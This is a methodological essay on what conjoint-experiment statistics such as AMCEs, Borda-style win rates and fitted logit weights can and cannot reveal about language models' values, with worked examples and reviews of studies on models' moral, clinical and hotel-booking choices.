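Abramson and colleagues care most about the first question, which is hard to answer with a normal survey. Twenty tasks reveal too little about one person's preferences, and Bansak and his co-authors think it is practically impossible to use typical conjoint data to estimate the share of voters who prefer an attribute. They are more hopeful about estimating a candidate's chance of winning a majority, but this requires a statistical model because a survey collects few choices for each possible contest. With eight two-level attributes, there are more than 16,000 possible contests between a man and a woman, while 1,000 people completing twenty tasks each make only 20,000 choices.

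Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, estimate the share of voters with a given preference. Like Mao and Zhao, they use a logit model, but they use a neural network to let its coefficients vary with a respondent's characteristics, such as party and education. The sign of a coefficient gives the direction of a preference, and its size gives the intensity.

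In data from an earlier experiment on political candidates, the average effects of gender and empathy were both near zero, but for different reasons. Acharya and colleagues find that 83% of respondents preferred female candidates, but that this preference was weak. Empathy split respondents sharply, with Democrats rewarding it and Republicans penalising it. These results depend on the assumption that the effects of attributes add up without interacting, unless the analyst includes interactions. They also capture differences between people only as far as the recorded characteristics predict them.

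Imai concluded in 2020 that the two sides agree on what the AMCE is and disagree only about which quantity is useful for a given purpose. That seems right. Voting theorists face the same choice, and Nitzan and Nitzan (2024), in *Balancing democracy*, compare majority rule and the Borda rule by how far each departs from respecting majorities and from respecting intensity of preference. The vote-share defence is weaker for research on AI models than for elections, because someone who uses an AMCE to describe a model's values is asking about preferences, and there may be no election for the AMCE to predict.

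### Ganter's average component preference

Many political scientists are in the same position. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, distinguishes studies of what respondents prefer from studies of what makes a profile win. He reviewed 61 articles with forced-choice experiments and found none that asked purely about the outcome of a selection process, though almost all estimated AMCEs. Bansak and his co-authors reviewed 82 articles on voting and found that 87% used vote shares or individual votes as a main outcome. Both findings can be true, since researchers often record votes to learn about preferences.

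Ganter's alternative, the average component preference, compares the levels of an attribute directly. The score for level $a$ against level $b$ is the rate at which respondents choose a profile with $a$ over a profile with $b$, minus 0.5, so zero means indifference. The average component preference of $a$ is the average of its scores against all the other levels.

For an attribute with two levels and independently drawn profiles, the average component preference equals the AMCE. In the five-voter example, men get 9 of the 20 votes cast in contests with women, so their average component preference is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. The measure therefore has the same problem with majorities as the AMCE.

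The two measures differ when an attribute has three or more levels. Suppose respondents choose young over middle-aged people 50% of the time, young over elderly people 60% of the time and middle-aged over elderly people 90% of the time. With equally frequent levels, the AMCE of young against middle-aged is

$$\frac23\left(\frac{0.5+0.6}{2}-\frac{0.5+0.9}{2}\right)=-0.1$$

Respondents are indifferent between the two groups when they compare them directly. The apparent preference for the middle-aged comes entirely from comparisons with the elderly. Ganter's method estimates the direct comparisons as well as their average, so it would show this indifference.

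The number of levels also limits how large an AMCE can be. Ganter proves that an AMCE must lie between $-(1-1/L)$ and $1-1/L$ when an attribute has $L$ equally frequent levels. A completely decisive attribute therefore has an AMCE of 0.5 if it has two levels, but could reach 0.9 if it has ten. The gap between the highest and lowest average component preference is 1 in both cases, so this gap is a fairer basis for comparing attributes. Ganter used it to rank attributes in data on the admission of immigrants to the United States, and found that job plans mattered most and gender least. But this ranking still combines direction and intensity across respondents.

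### Who votes when a model answers

The vote-share reading assumes a population of voters. Experiments on a single model usually substitute repeated answers to the same prompts, and these tend to agree. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in healthcare, asked 19 model configurations each question ten times. Answers were on five- or seven-point scales, and the median share of a configuration's most common answer was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measures the spread of answers by their entropy, which is zero if six repeated answers are identical and about 0.45 if one of them differs. The four models in that study were mostly consistent, though o3 varied more than the others.

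One can read an average over repeated answers as a share of decisions. If a model decided thousands of rescues with one answer each, and the cases resembled those in the experiment, the AMCE of young against elderly would be the effect of age on a group's chance of rescue. But the answers all come from the same probabilities, so they don't contain factions with different rankings, as an electorate can. A majority vote among a hundred answers to one prompt would usually pick the most probable answer.

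The shares also depend on the temperature setting. Suppose a model answers with a single token and picks the young group with probability 0.8 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probability rises to 0.94, at temperature 2 it falls to 0.67, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the young group. In a design that always pairs young with elderly, the AMCE could therefore range from 0.33 to 1 across these settings, even though the direction of the preference stays the same.

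Prompt wordings resemble voters more closely, because a model can rank the options differently under each wording. If it put party first under three wordings and gender first under two, the results could reproduce the five-voter example exactly. The AMCE would then be an effect on the share of requests, provided that users phrase their requests in these ways and proportions. A handful of templates written by a research team may not meet that condition.

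Some researchers assign the model personas, such as a person of a given age and political party. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) uses personas with the Moral Machine dilemmas. An AMCE averaged over personas describes the result of a simulated election. It could be a useful forecast if the personas voted like the people they represent, but Hung and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do. Their simulated participants often came close to the overall popularity of each attribute level but poorly predicted which complete profiles people chose, what individuals chose and how subgroups differed. Hung and colleagues add that even the match in overall popularity may partly come from models recalling the published results.

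A pool of several models is more like a real electorate, since each model can have its own preferences. The vote-share reading makes sense if a user is equally likely to encounter any of the models, or if the models decide by committee with one vote each. Neither is true of most products, and an equal average gives a little-used model as much influence as the most popular one. The five-voter problem also fully applies here. If three models slightly favour one side and two strongly favour the other, the pooled effect can favour the side preferred by the two.

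A single model is easier to study than a person in one respect. *Estimands*, a chapter of a software guide for conjoint analysis, points out that almost any forced-choice design can provide population averages, but estimating one respondent's preferences requires much more data. A model can supply that data, so researchers can measure the direction and intensity of its preference directly instead of inferring them from an average. They can measure direction with pairs that differ in one attribute, and intensity with pairs in which other attributes compete.

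### Disagreement and indecision

In the Moral Machine experiment, the effects of species and number of characters on people's choices are about 0.6, which in that paired design means people spared the favoured side about 80% of the time. Three quite different kinds of respondents could produce an effect of this size.

| Respondents | Agreement when the same respondent sees the same dilemma twice | AMCE |
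|---|---|---|
| Many people with firm views, 80% of whom always favour one side | 100% | 0.6 |
| One respondent who picks that side with probability 0.8 every time | 68% | 0.6 |
| One respondent with a fixed rule that favours that side in 80% of the dilemmas | 100% | 0.6 |

The people with firm views disagree with each other. The respondent who picks with probability 0.8 is undecided, and gives the same answer to a repeated dilemma with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. The respondent with the fixed rule always answers the same dilemma the same way. It might, for example, save the larger group unless that group is crossing illegally. A researcher can tell indecision from a fixed rule by repeating the dilemmas, but not from the AMCE alone.

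Real people disagree with each other and are also indecisive themselves. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published studies and repeated each respondent's first task at the end, with the two profiles switched. On average, respondents made the same choice only 77% of the time. None of the 9,472 respondents in their surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

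Clayton and colleagues treat the inconsistency as error. If a respondent has a fixed preference but reports the opposite with probability $\tau$, two answers agree with probability $1-2\tau(1-\tau)$, and the observed AMCE is $1-2\tau$ times the true one. Agreement of 75% implies that about 15% of answers are wrong and that the AMCE is about 30% too small. A human effect of 0.6 could then come from a population in which 93% firmly favour one side, since the share of answers favouring that side would be $0.93\times0.85+0.07\times0.15\approx0.80$. The error rate in the Moral Machine may be quite different, because these eight studies covered topics such as housing, immigration and political candidates.

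Clayton and colleagues correct for the error by dividing the observed AMCE by $1-2\tau$. For the undecided respondent in the table, $\tau$ is 0.2 and the corrected AMCE is $0.6/0.6=1$, an absolute preference. The correction is reasonable if the other 20% of answers are mistakes, but wrong if the respondent is really undecided. It is unclear which description fits a language model, whose answers vary because the software draws them at random.

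Takemoto's measure of distance between models and people doesn't separate disagreement from indecision. If a model and people both saved the larger group 80% of the time, they would match on that attribute even if the model were undecided in every dilemma and most people were certain. A fairer comparison would require repeating dilemmas for both. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes such a design for people, who chose between patients needing a kidney. Six scenarios, which the researchers chose to vary in difficulty, appeared twice in every session and again in later sessions. Researchers could use a similar design to check whether a model is undecided in the same cases as people.

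### Rankings based on win rates

Similar averaging takes place in studies that don't report AMCEs at all. Researchers who want to rank options from pairwise choices often fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score $u$ and assumes that

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

AI companies use the same formula to learn, from human feedback, which answers a chatbot should give. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the choices also depend on something missing from the data, such as who is choosing. They prove that, if the data are unlimited and every pair of options appears equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, which they define as an option's average probability of being chosen over the others.

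*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the method can therefore go against majorities, as the Borda count is known to do. Among the five voters, for example, the male Republican beats each of the other three candidates by three votes to two. But the female Republican has ten Borda points to his nine, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes would rank her first.

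Borda scores also capture only a narrow kind of intensity, based on how many alternatives a respondent ranks between two options. They don't measure how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving out the information would hurt the poorer students far more than it would benefit the others. But each student's choice between two options counts equally, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

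Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, rank a model's values by average win rates directly. They took 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit, had GPT-4o label the main value behind each option, and asked three models to choose. They grouped the labels into four broad values. A value's overall score is the average of its win rates against the other three:

$$R_i=\tfrac13\,(R_{ij}+R_{ik}+R_{il})$$

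All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. But, as with Borda scores, a value can score higher overall than another and still lose to it when the two conflict. Suppose growth wins 45% of its conflicts with connection, 90% with security and 80% with achievement, while connection wins 55% of its conflicts with growth and 60% with both security and achievement. Averaging these rates gives growth a score of 0.72 and connection 0.58, even though the model chose connection more often when the two conflicted. The direct win rate $R_{ij}$ is therefore better evidence for a claim about two particular values.

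Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the variation in these rates comes mainly from differences between the dilemmas and very little from repeated sampling. The Reddit posts correspond to the voters. A win rate of 0.6 for growth over connection would mean the model chose growth in 60% of the posts where the two conflicted. The same model could have a different rate on posts from a forum with different problems.

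## What a value weight would have to be

A value weight belongs to a particular kind of decision rule. The chooser gives each option points for each of its attributes, adds them up and takes the option with the higher total. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024), a general introduction from the British civil service to choosing between options when objectives conflict, writes the total as

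$$V=w_1v_1+w_2v_2+w_3v_3+\dots$$

Each $v$ scores the option on one attribute, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best (the guide uses 0 to 100). The weight $w$ is therefore the number of points an option gains by moving from the worst level of that attribute to the best.

Choosers are rarely perfectly consistent, so economists add a random term to each total. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, set out the usual version. If the random terms follow what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is

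$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sigma(V_A-V_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is large if the random part is small. This is the logit formula that Mao and Zhao fitted to their simulated immigration officers, with the amount of noise made explicit.

Reading an AMCE as a weight in this formula requires four assumptions about the model. First, it ranks the options in a stable order. Second, the points for one attribute don't depend on the other attributes. Third, the points for different attributes refer to known levels, so that they share a scale. Fourth, the amount of noise is known, or at least the same for everything being compared.

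### A stable order and points that add up

Some simple rules for choosing produce no stable order. *Ordinal aggregation and strict preferences for multi-attributed alternatives* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2002) studies choosers who consider only which attributes favour each option, and ignore by how much. Such a chooser might, for example, pick whichever rescue plan is better on more attributes.

| Plan | Lives saved | Cost | Speed |
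|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | worst | middle |
| B | middle | best | worst |
| C | worst | middle | best |

Suppose a chooser picks whichever plan is better on more attributes. Plan A beats B on lives and speed, B beats C on lives and cost, and C beats A on cost and speed. No scoring system that gives each plan a total can reproduce these choices, because each plan would need a higher total than the one it beats. An experimenter who randomised the three levels of each attribute would still find sizeable AMCEs. If the chooser tosses a coin when two plans tie, switching any of the attributes from worst to best raises a plan's chance of selection by 37 percentage points on average. The cycle can't be detected from that figure, so a claim about weights needs a separate test of transitivity (whether a chooser that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

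The order may also change with the context. Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, start from the same weighted sum but let the weights depend on what the respondent is looking at. An experiment that shows only a candidate's age and gender directs all the attention to those two attributes, although a voter would consider many others. In their model, an experiment can therefore exaggerate an effect, reverse its sign or change which attribute looks most important. They predicted that effects would shrink or even reverse as the number of attributes increased, and both existing conjoint data and their own experiments supported this prediction. Their respondents were people, but if language models behave similarly, a weight measured with three attributes may not hold with nine.

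Points can be added across attributes only if the trade-off between any two attributes stays the same whatever the level of a third. According to the Government Analysis Function, a practical warning sign is that people asked to compare two attributes reply "it depends". GPT-3.5 gave a similar answer when Mao and Zhao interviewed it, saying that earlier visits to the United States could count against a refugee in particular. A model that saves the larger group unless that group is crossing the road illegally also has no single weight for group size.

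Under an additive rule, an attribute adds the same number of points to an option's total in every case, and its effect on choices can still vary. The rule in the boat example can be written as a sum of points, but youth changed the outcome only when the two groups were the same size.

### Absolute and narrow priorities

Suppose all four assumptions hold and there is no noise. A chooser compares two profiles, each with three yes/no attributes. Each level is equally likely, the experimenter draws the profiles independently, and the chooser tosses a coin if they are identical. The table gives the total for each of the eight possible profiles under three sets of weights.

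| Attributes present | Weights 3.1, 2, 1 | Weights 1000, 10, 1 | Weights 2.9, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 6.1 | 1011 | 5.9 |
| first and second | 5.1 | 1010 | 4.9 |
| first and third | 4.1 | 1001 | 3.9 |
| first only | 3.1 | 1000 | 2.9 |
| second and third | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| second only | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| third only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With weights of 3.1, 2 and 1, the profiles are already in order from best to worst. A profile that ranks above $r$ others wins $(r+0.5)/8$ of its contests, where the 0.5 comes from the coin toss against its own copy. The four profiles with the first attribute rank above 7, 6, 5 and 4 others, or 5.5 on average. The four without it rank above 3, 2, 1 and 0, or 1.5 on average. The AMCE of the first attribute is therefore

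$$\frac{5.5-1.5}{8}=0.5$$

The same calculation gives 0.25 for the second attribute and 0.125 for the third.

Weights of 1000, 10 and 1 put the eight profiles in the same order as weights of 3.1, 2 and 1, so every choice and every AMCE is the same. Yet the chooser with a top weight of 3.1 barely prefers the first attribute to the other two combined, while the chooser with a top weight of 1000 considers it about ninety times as important as the other two combined. Lowering the top weight from 3.1 to 2.9 reverses one contest, so that the profile with only the second and third attributes beats the profile with only the first. This changes all three AMCEs, to 0.4375, 0.3125 and 0.1875, although the much larger change to 1000, 10 and 1 left them all the same.

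Small differences in weight can also produce large differences in AMCE. Weights of 1.03, 1.02 and 1.01 rank the profiles in the same order as 2.9, 2 and 1, so they give the same AMCEs of 0.4375, 0.3125 and 0.1875. The first attribute has more than twice the effect of the third, although its weight is only 2% larger. A noise-free additive chooser can have only two sets of AMCEs in this design, as long as all three weights are positive and different and no two profiles tie.

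A lexicographic rule ranks attributes in a fixed order of priority and decides by the first one on which the options differ. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* derives the exact conditions under which a weighted sum reproduces such a rule when attributes have a limited number of levels. With yes/no attributes, each weight only has to exceed the sum of all the smaller ones. An AMCE of 0.5 therefore puts a lower limit on the top weight but no upper limit, so it cannot show whether the top attribute has absolute priority or only narrowly outweighs the others combined. Any weights that researchers fit to noise-free choices from this design have the same limitation.

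The difference matters once the cases change. If a fourth attribute is worth 0.2 points to both choosers, the one with weights of 3.1, 2 and 1 will give up the first attribute for the other three, which are worth 3.2 together, while the one with a weight of 1000 will not. If the first attribute were "nobody dies", a developer would want to know which kind of chooser the model was. An experimenter can find out by adding competing attributes until the model gives up the first one, or by steadily shrinking the difference on the first attribute. If an attribute varies continuously, as a patient's chance of survival does, no finite weight can represent an absolute priority, because a chooser with that priority would refuse to trade away even the smallest improvement.

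### How noise changes the effects

With a single yes/no attribute and $\sigma=1$ in the logit formula, a chooser who values the attribute at 1 point picks the profile that has it in 73% of the contests in which the profiles differ. The AMCE is then $0.73-0.5=0.23$. For a chooser who values the attribute at 3 points, the share is 95% and the AMCE is 0.45. Someone who took the AMCE as a weight would conclude that the second chooser values the attribute roughly twice as much as the first, when the utility difference is three times as large.

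But the second chooser may not care more. A weight of 1 with $\sigma=3$ gives the same probabilities as a weight of 3 with $\sigma=1$, because only their product enters the formula. As Hess and Train put it, utility has no units. For a model that answers with a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to one third has the same effect as tripling every weight. The AMCE rises from 0.23 to 0.45, so a model that is only more decisive looks like one that cares more.

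Random token sampling is only part of the noise. For Hess and Train, the random term covers every influence on a choice that the researcher left out of the analysis. In a language model, that could include the characters' names, the order of the sentences or the phrase that introduces the dilemma. Two models might give age the same weight relative to size, but if one reacts more to phrasing, all of its measured effects will be smaller, even at a temperature of zero.

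This makes it risky to compare many models at once. Hess and Train discuss shoppers who respond strongly both to rebates on efficient appliances and to attractive loans. These shoppers may like both incentives, or they may be less influenced by everything the researcher didn't record, which makes all their coefficients larger. Hess and Train show that no statistical model can separate the two explanations using choices alone, although several published papers claim to have done so. The GPT-4 models' very large effects for species and number could likewise come from unusually strong priorities or from steadier choices.

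Noise scales all the weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratios. It does change the ratios of the AMCEs, as in the example of the chooser with weights of 3.1, 2 and 1.

| Noise | First attribute | Second attribute | Third attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| moderate ($\sigma=1$) | 0.404 | 0.246 | 0.121 |
| heavy ($\sigma=0.1$) | 0.076 | 0.049 | 0.025 |

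Heavy noise helps reveal the weights. The AMCEs in the last row are nearly proportional to the weights, whereas in the first row their ratios are 4 to 2 to 1 whether the top weight is 3.1 or 1000. Noise of this kind carries information because a chooser who picks A only 55% of the time must find the two options almost equally good. With moderate noise, weights of 1000, 10 and 1 give AMCEs of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.06, which differ from those in the middle row. Researchers rely on this information when they fit a logit model to noisy choices.

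The logit formula also assumes that mistakes are more common when the options are close. Clayton and colleagues expected people to repeat their choices more reliably when the two profiles differed more, but found no systematic evidence of this in realistic designs. If mistakes are equally common in easy and hard choices, they shrink every AMCE by the same factor, and their frequency can't show how close the options were. A researcher who applied the logit formula would then mistake carelessness for evidence of how strongly values are held. It isn't obvious which pattern a language model's mistakes follow, but a researcher could find out by repeating easy and hard dilemmas many times each.

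### One life against two, or one against a hundred

The size of an effect also depends on how far apart the experimenter sets the levels. Suppose a chooser gives 0.1 points for each life saved and 1 point if the group is young, with $\sigma=1$. One experimenter tests groups of one and two people, and another tests groups of one and a hundred. Both use young and elderly groups.

| Group sizes in the experiment | AMCE of size | AMCE of age |
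|---|---|---|
| one or two | 0.022 | 0.231 |
| one or a hundred | 0.500 | 0.116 |

For the same chooser, age seems ten times as important as the number of lives in the first experiment but only a quarter as important in the second. The effect of age itself is halved in the second experiment because the group sizes differ in half of the contests, and in those contests a difference of 99 lives practically settles the choice.

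The civil service guide warns of a similar error when people set weights by hand. Inexperienced analysts base weights on which criterion sounds most important, so they might give safety a very high weight even if the safest and least safe options hardly differ. The Government Analysis Function calls this invalid and recommends "swing weighting", in which people compare the improvement from the worst to the best level on one criterion with the improvement from the worst to the best level on another. A swing weight always refers to two stated levels, so a weight for safety is incomplete without a description of how safe the best and worst options are.

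Increases of the same size may also differ in value, depending on where they start. In the guide's example of a crisis response centre, an increase from 80 to 100 calls an hour is worth 50 points on a 100-point scale, while an increase from 180 to 200 is worth about 10. If a model values lives this way, the second life saved could count for more than the hundredth, and no single number would describe how much it values a life.

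Some attributes have natural levels, but most in moral experiments don't. The number effect in the Moral Machine comes from groups with one to four extra members. The status effect comes from comparing executives with homeless people, and would presumably be smaller for executives versus office clerks. Asking whether the model gives more weight to "number" or "status" in general makes little sense, because choosing levels further apart for either attribute could have made its effect larger.

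Better statistics can't fully solve this problem. Besides the gap between an attribute's most and least preferred levels, Ganter proposes ranking attributes by the average distance of their levels from indifference. In the immigration data, occupation ranks differently under the two measures. Neither measure corrects for the choice of levels, so a survey with a less attractive set of job plans could produce a different ranking.

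### Three meanings of "the model values X"

In the simplest sense, a value weight on X means that X changes what the model chooses. The AMCE is enough to support this causal claim if the randomisation is sound and the estimate's other assumptions hold. Hainmueller and colleagues proposed the AMCE for this purpose, and Ganter counts its causal nature among the reasons not to use it to describe preferences. The claim covers only the mix of cases and the prompts in the experiment, but it can still be important. GPT-4's preference for women in the immigration experiment is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model to screen applicants, whatever the reason.

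A stronger meaning is that the model would give up a certain amount of something else for X. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for a loss on another. With fitted weights, this trade-off is the ratio of two weights. For example, *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of lecture slides, divides an attribute's coefficient by the income coefficient to get willingness to pay. The scale of the noise cancels out, and the ratio is in units of the objective given up.

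For the chooser with 0.1 points per life, being young is worth $1/0.1=10$ lives. Dividing the AMCE for youth by the AMCE for group size, converted to an effect per life, gives about 10 in the experiment with one or two people and about 23 in the experiment with one or a hundred. The ratio from the first experiment is right only because one extra life changes the totals so little. A chooser with an absolute priority has no trade-off rate, but dividing its AMCEs would still give a ratio.

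The strongest meaning is that the model acts on X for its own sake. Even a correct trade-off rate doesn't establish this, because X may stand in for something else. Imai mentions the distinction between taste-based and statistical discrimination. An employer may reject women out of dislike, or because he uses gender to guess at something he can't observe. Similarly, a model that saves the young may be acting on youth itself or on the years of life they have left. An experimenter could test this by stating each person's remaining life expectancy. If age no longer mattered between people with the same number of years left, age was probably a proxy for those years.

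A preference that survives this test might still be superficial. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper on language models, argues that a stable pattern of output isn't necessarily a value. A value-like disposition should influence perception, planning and action across superficial changes in the situation, persist when nobody is there to approve, and fit coherently with the model's other commitments. Accurate self-report is neither necessary nor sufficient. A preference that came from training can still qualify, since people also acquire their values from others, but it must be more than an instruction that a different prompt could replace.

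*AI Wellbeing* (2025) derives a similarly demanding standard from the theory that beliefs and desires are dispositions to behave in certain ways. On this view, one has to check whether a system's dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. The paper's examples are language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and goals. One started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and such agents also consult their goals to decide which new observations deserve attention. If the agent chose the party over another event in a forced choice, that would be a very small part of the evidence that it wanted the party. It would be stronger evidence if the agent noticed that a guest was free on the day, remembered to invite her and kept working on the party when no one had asked about it.

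## Weights and trade-off rates fitted to models' choices

An analyst can estimate value weights directly from a model's choices instead of inferring them from AMCEs. She assumes an additive rule, finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable, and tests the fitted rule on choices she set aside. Several research groups have fitted weights or utilities to language models' choices, with options ranging from hypothetical drugs to human lives.

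### Predicting new choices

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models pairs of options with four attributes, each low, medium or high. In one version, the options were drugs that differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the one that would do most for patients over five years. Other versions used public policies and software. Each option beat its rival on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

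Freedman and Toni then fitted a logistic formula to the choices:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_f \beta_f\,d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model picks option A, $d_f$ is A's level minus B's on attribute $f$ (from −2 to 2), and $\beta_f$ is the weight of one level. The constant $\beta_0$ accounts for any general tendency to pick A.

They tested four models, each with and without extended reasoning. For each of these eight settings and each topic, they estimated the weights from 400 problems and used them to predict the choices in 100 others. Predicting new choices is a much harder test than fitting known ones, because a flexible enough formula can fit almost any set of choices but will predict new ones badly unless it has captured a real pattern.

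The formula predicted 80.4% of the held-out choices. A coin would get 50%, but a fairer comparison is a rule that gives all four attributes the same weight, which got 69.2%. So 19 of the 30 points above chance come from knowing that high levels are better than low ones, and only 11 come from the weights. (A rule that picks the option with more winning attributes got 63.4%.)

No formula could have predicted the model's choices much better. Each problem appeared in four versions, with the options and attributes in different orders, and the model answered each version three times. On average, two of the twelve answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time. A rule that always gives the same answer to the same problem can therefore match at most roughly 85% of the model's answers.

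Unlike AMCEs, the weights show how a model trades attributes off against each other. When Qwen3-14B chose between policies without extended reasoning, effectiveness had 40% of the total weight, compliance and safety had 22% each, and ease of implementation had 16%. A one-level advantage in effectiveness therefore outweighs a one-level disadvantage in any other attribute, but not in both compliance and safety. Freedman and Toni checked the weights by setting one attribute at a time to medium for both policies and recording how often the choice changed. Effectiveness accounted for 45% of the total effect and the other attributes for 16% to 20% each, which is close to the fitted weights.

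A more flexible formula that let each combination of differences have its own probability predicted 80.6% of choices, hardly more than the additive one. This is some evidence that the points combine by addition in these problems, although 400 problems contain few examples of any one combination.

### The reasons a model gives

The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most in each choice. Freedman and Toni compared this answer with the fitted driver, the attribute that contributes the most points to the predicted option. The driver is not always the attribute with the largest weight. In the policy example, a two-level lead on safety contributes slightly more than a one-level lead on effectiveness, even though effectiveness has the larger weight.

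The named attribute matched the fitted driver in 61.0% of cases. When the researchers asked the model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was, the highest-scoring attribute matched the driver in 61.3%. Some of the mismatches are cases where two attributes contributed almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were most similar, the model named an attribute other than the driver 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

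Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute that drove the choice according to the fitted formula differed from the one the model named, and removed one attribute from the description of both options. Removing the formula's attribute changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36%. The formula was the better guide to what influenced the choice, but the named attribute often mattered too.

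The models' explanations weren't arbitrary either. In two control versions, Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant attribute, either packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The models named this attribute as decisive in at most 0.3% of cases, and the fitted formula identified it as the driver of the choice in at most 1.6%. A formula that had picked up meaningless patterns in the prompts would probably have given these attributes more influence.

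### Clinical values as shares

The attributes in these problems were stated in the prompt. To estimate weights for abstract values, someone first has to decide which values each option serves. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas for *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, each with two defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. They labelled each recommendation as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral towards (0) each of four values from medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Respondents did not see the labels.

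Twelve models answered every dilemma ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each one once. For each respondent, Chandak and colleagues fitted

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_A\Delta_A+w_B\Delta_B+w_N\Delta_N+w_J\Delta_J$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two recommendations' labels on a value. They then turned the four weights into shares that sum to 100%, using a formula called the softmax:

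$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{w_v/T}}{e^{w_A/T}+e^{w_B/T}+e^{w_N/T}+e^{w_J/T}},\qquad T=0.262$$

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's softmax share for beneficence is eleven times its share for autonomy, but the ratio of two shares depends only on the difference between the weights. A ratio of eleven means that the weight on beneficence is larger by $0.262\times\ln 11\approx 0.63$, not that it is eleven times as large. The weights could be 0.64 and 0.01, or 2.63 and 2.00, in which case the weight on beneficence is only about 30% larger. The weight on autonomy could even be negative, because the softmax gives every value a positive share. Because only differences between weights affect the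 shares, someone who ignores all four values gets 25% on each, as does someone who cares strongly and equally about all of them.

The shares also depend on how noisy a respondent's choices are. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give a top share of 41%. If a respondent had the same relative priorities but half as much noise, the fitted weights would be twice as large and the top share would be 56%. Chandak and colleagues chose $T$ by simulating 500 respondents whose true weights sum to 1 and finding the value that best recovered those weights. The conversion is accurate for respondents like these, but real models and physicians may not resemble them.

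This complicates the comparison with the pooled physicians, because disagreement among the 25 physicians affects the fit in the same way as indecision in one person, making the pooled weights smaller and the shares more even. When Chandak and colleagues instead estimated weights for each physician within a joint model, the group's share for autonomy rose from 44% to 56%.

A gap of 0.63 is also surprisingly small for a model as consistent as GPT-5.2. If one recommendation promotes beneficence, the other promotes autonomy and nothing else is at stake, the formula predicts that GPT-5.2 will choose beneficence 65% of the time. Yet GPT-5.2 gave the same answer all ten times in at least three quarters of the dilemmas. Many of its answers must therefore depend on details that the labels leave out, and the formula treats the influence of those details as noise.

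When eight other physicians relabelled the dilemmas, they agreed with the original labels 70% of the time. With the new labels, only six of the twelve models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order of all four values. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed much less, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro were still the furthest away. There is therefore stronger evidence that these three models have unusual priorities for a doctor than there is for the percentages in their profiles.

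### Paying for the hotel club

Dividing one weight by another cancels out the noise. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked models to book hotel rooms in Hong Kong for a user. Each model made 240 choices between two rooms that differed in price and six amenities, including the view, the floor and access to the hotel's club. After fitting a logit formula, the researchers calculated the model's willingness to pay for each amenity as

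$$\text{WTP}_k=-\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

where $\beta_{\text{price}}$ is the effect of one extra Hong Kong dollar. It is normally negative, so the minus sign makes the result positive for anything desirable. The coefficients in the table are for attributes rescaled to the same spread, and the last row converts them back into money.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
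| Coefficient of club access | 1.94 | 3.72 | 9.94 |
| Coefficient of price | −1.17 | −3.12 | −13.25 |
| Willingness to pay for club access | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 |

Gemini's willingness to pay for the club is less than half of Llama's, even though its coefficient for the club is five times as large. All of Gemini's coefficients are large because the attributes explain its choices much better than Llama's. In an earlier survey, human guests were willing to pay HK$437 for the club.

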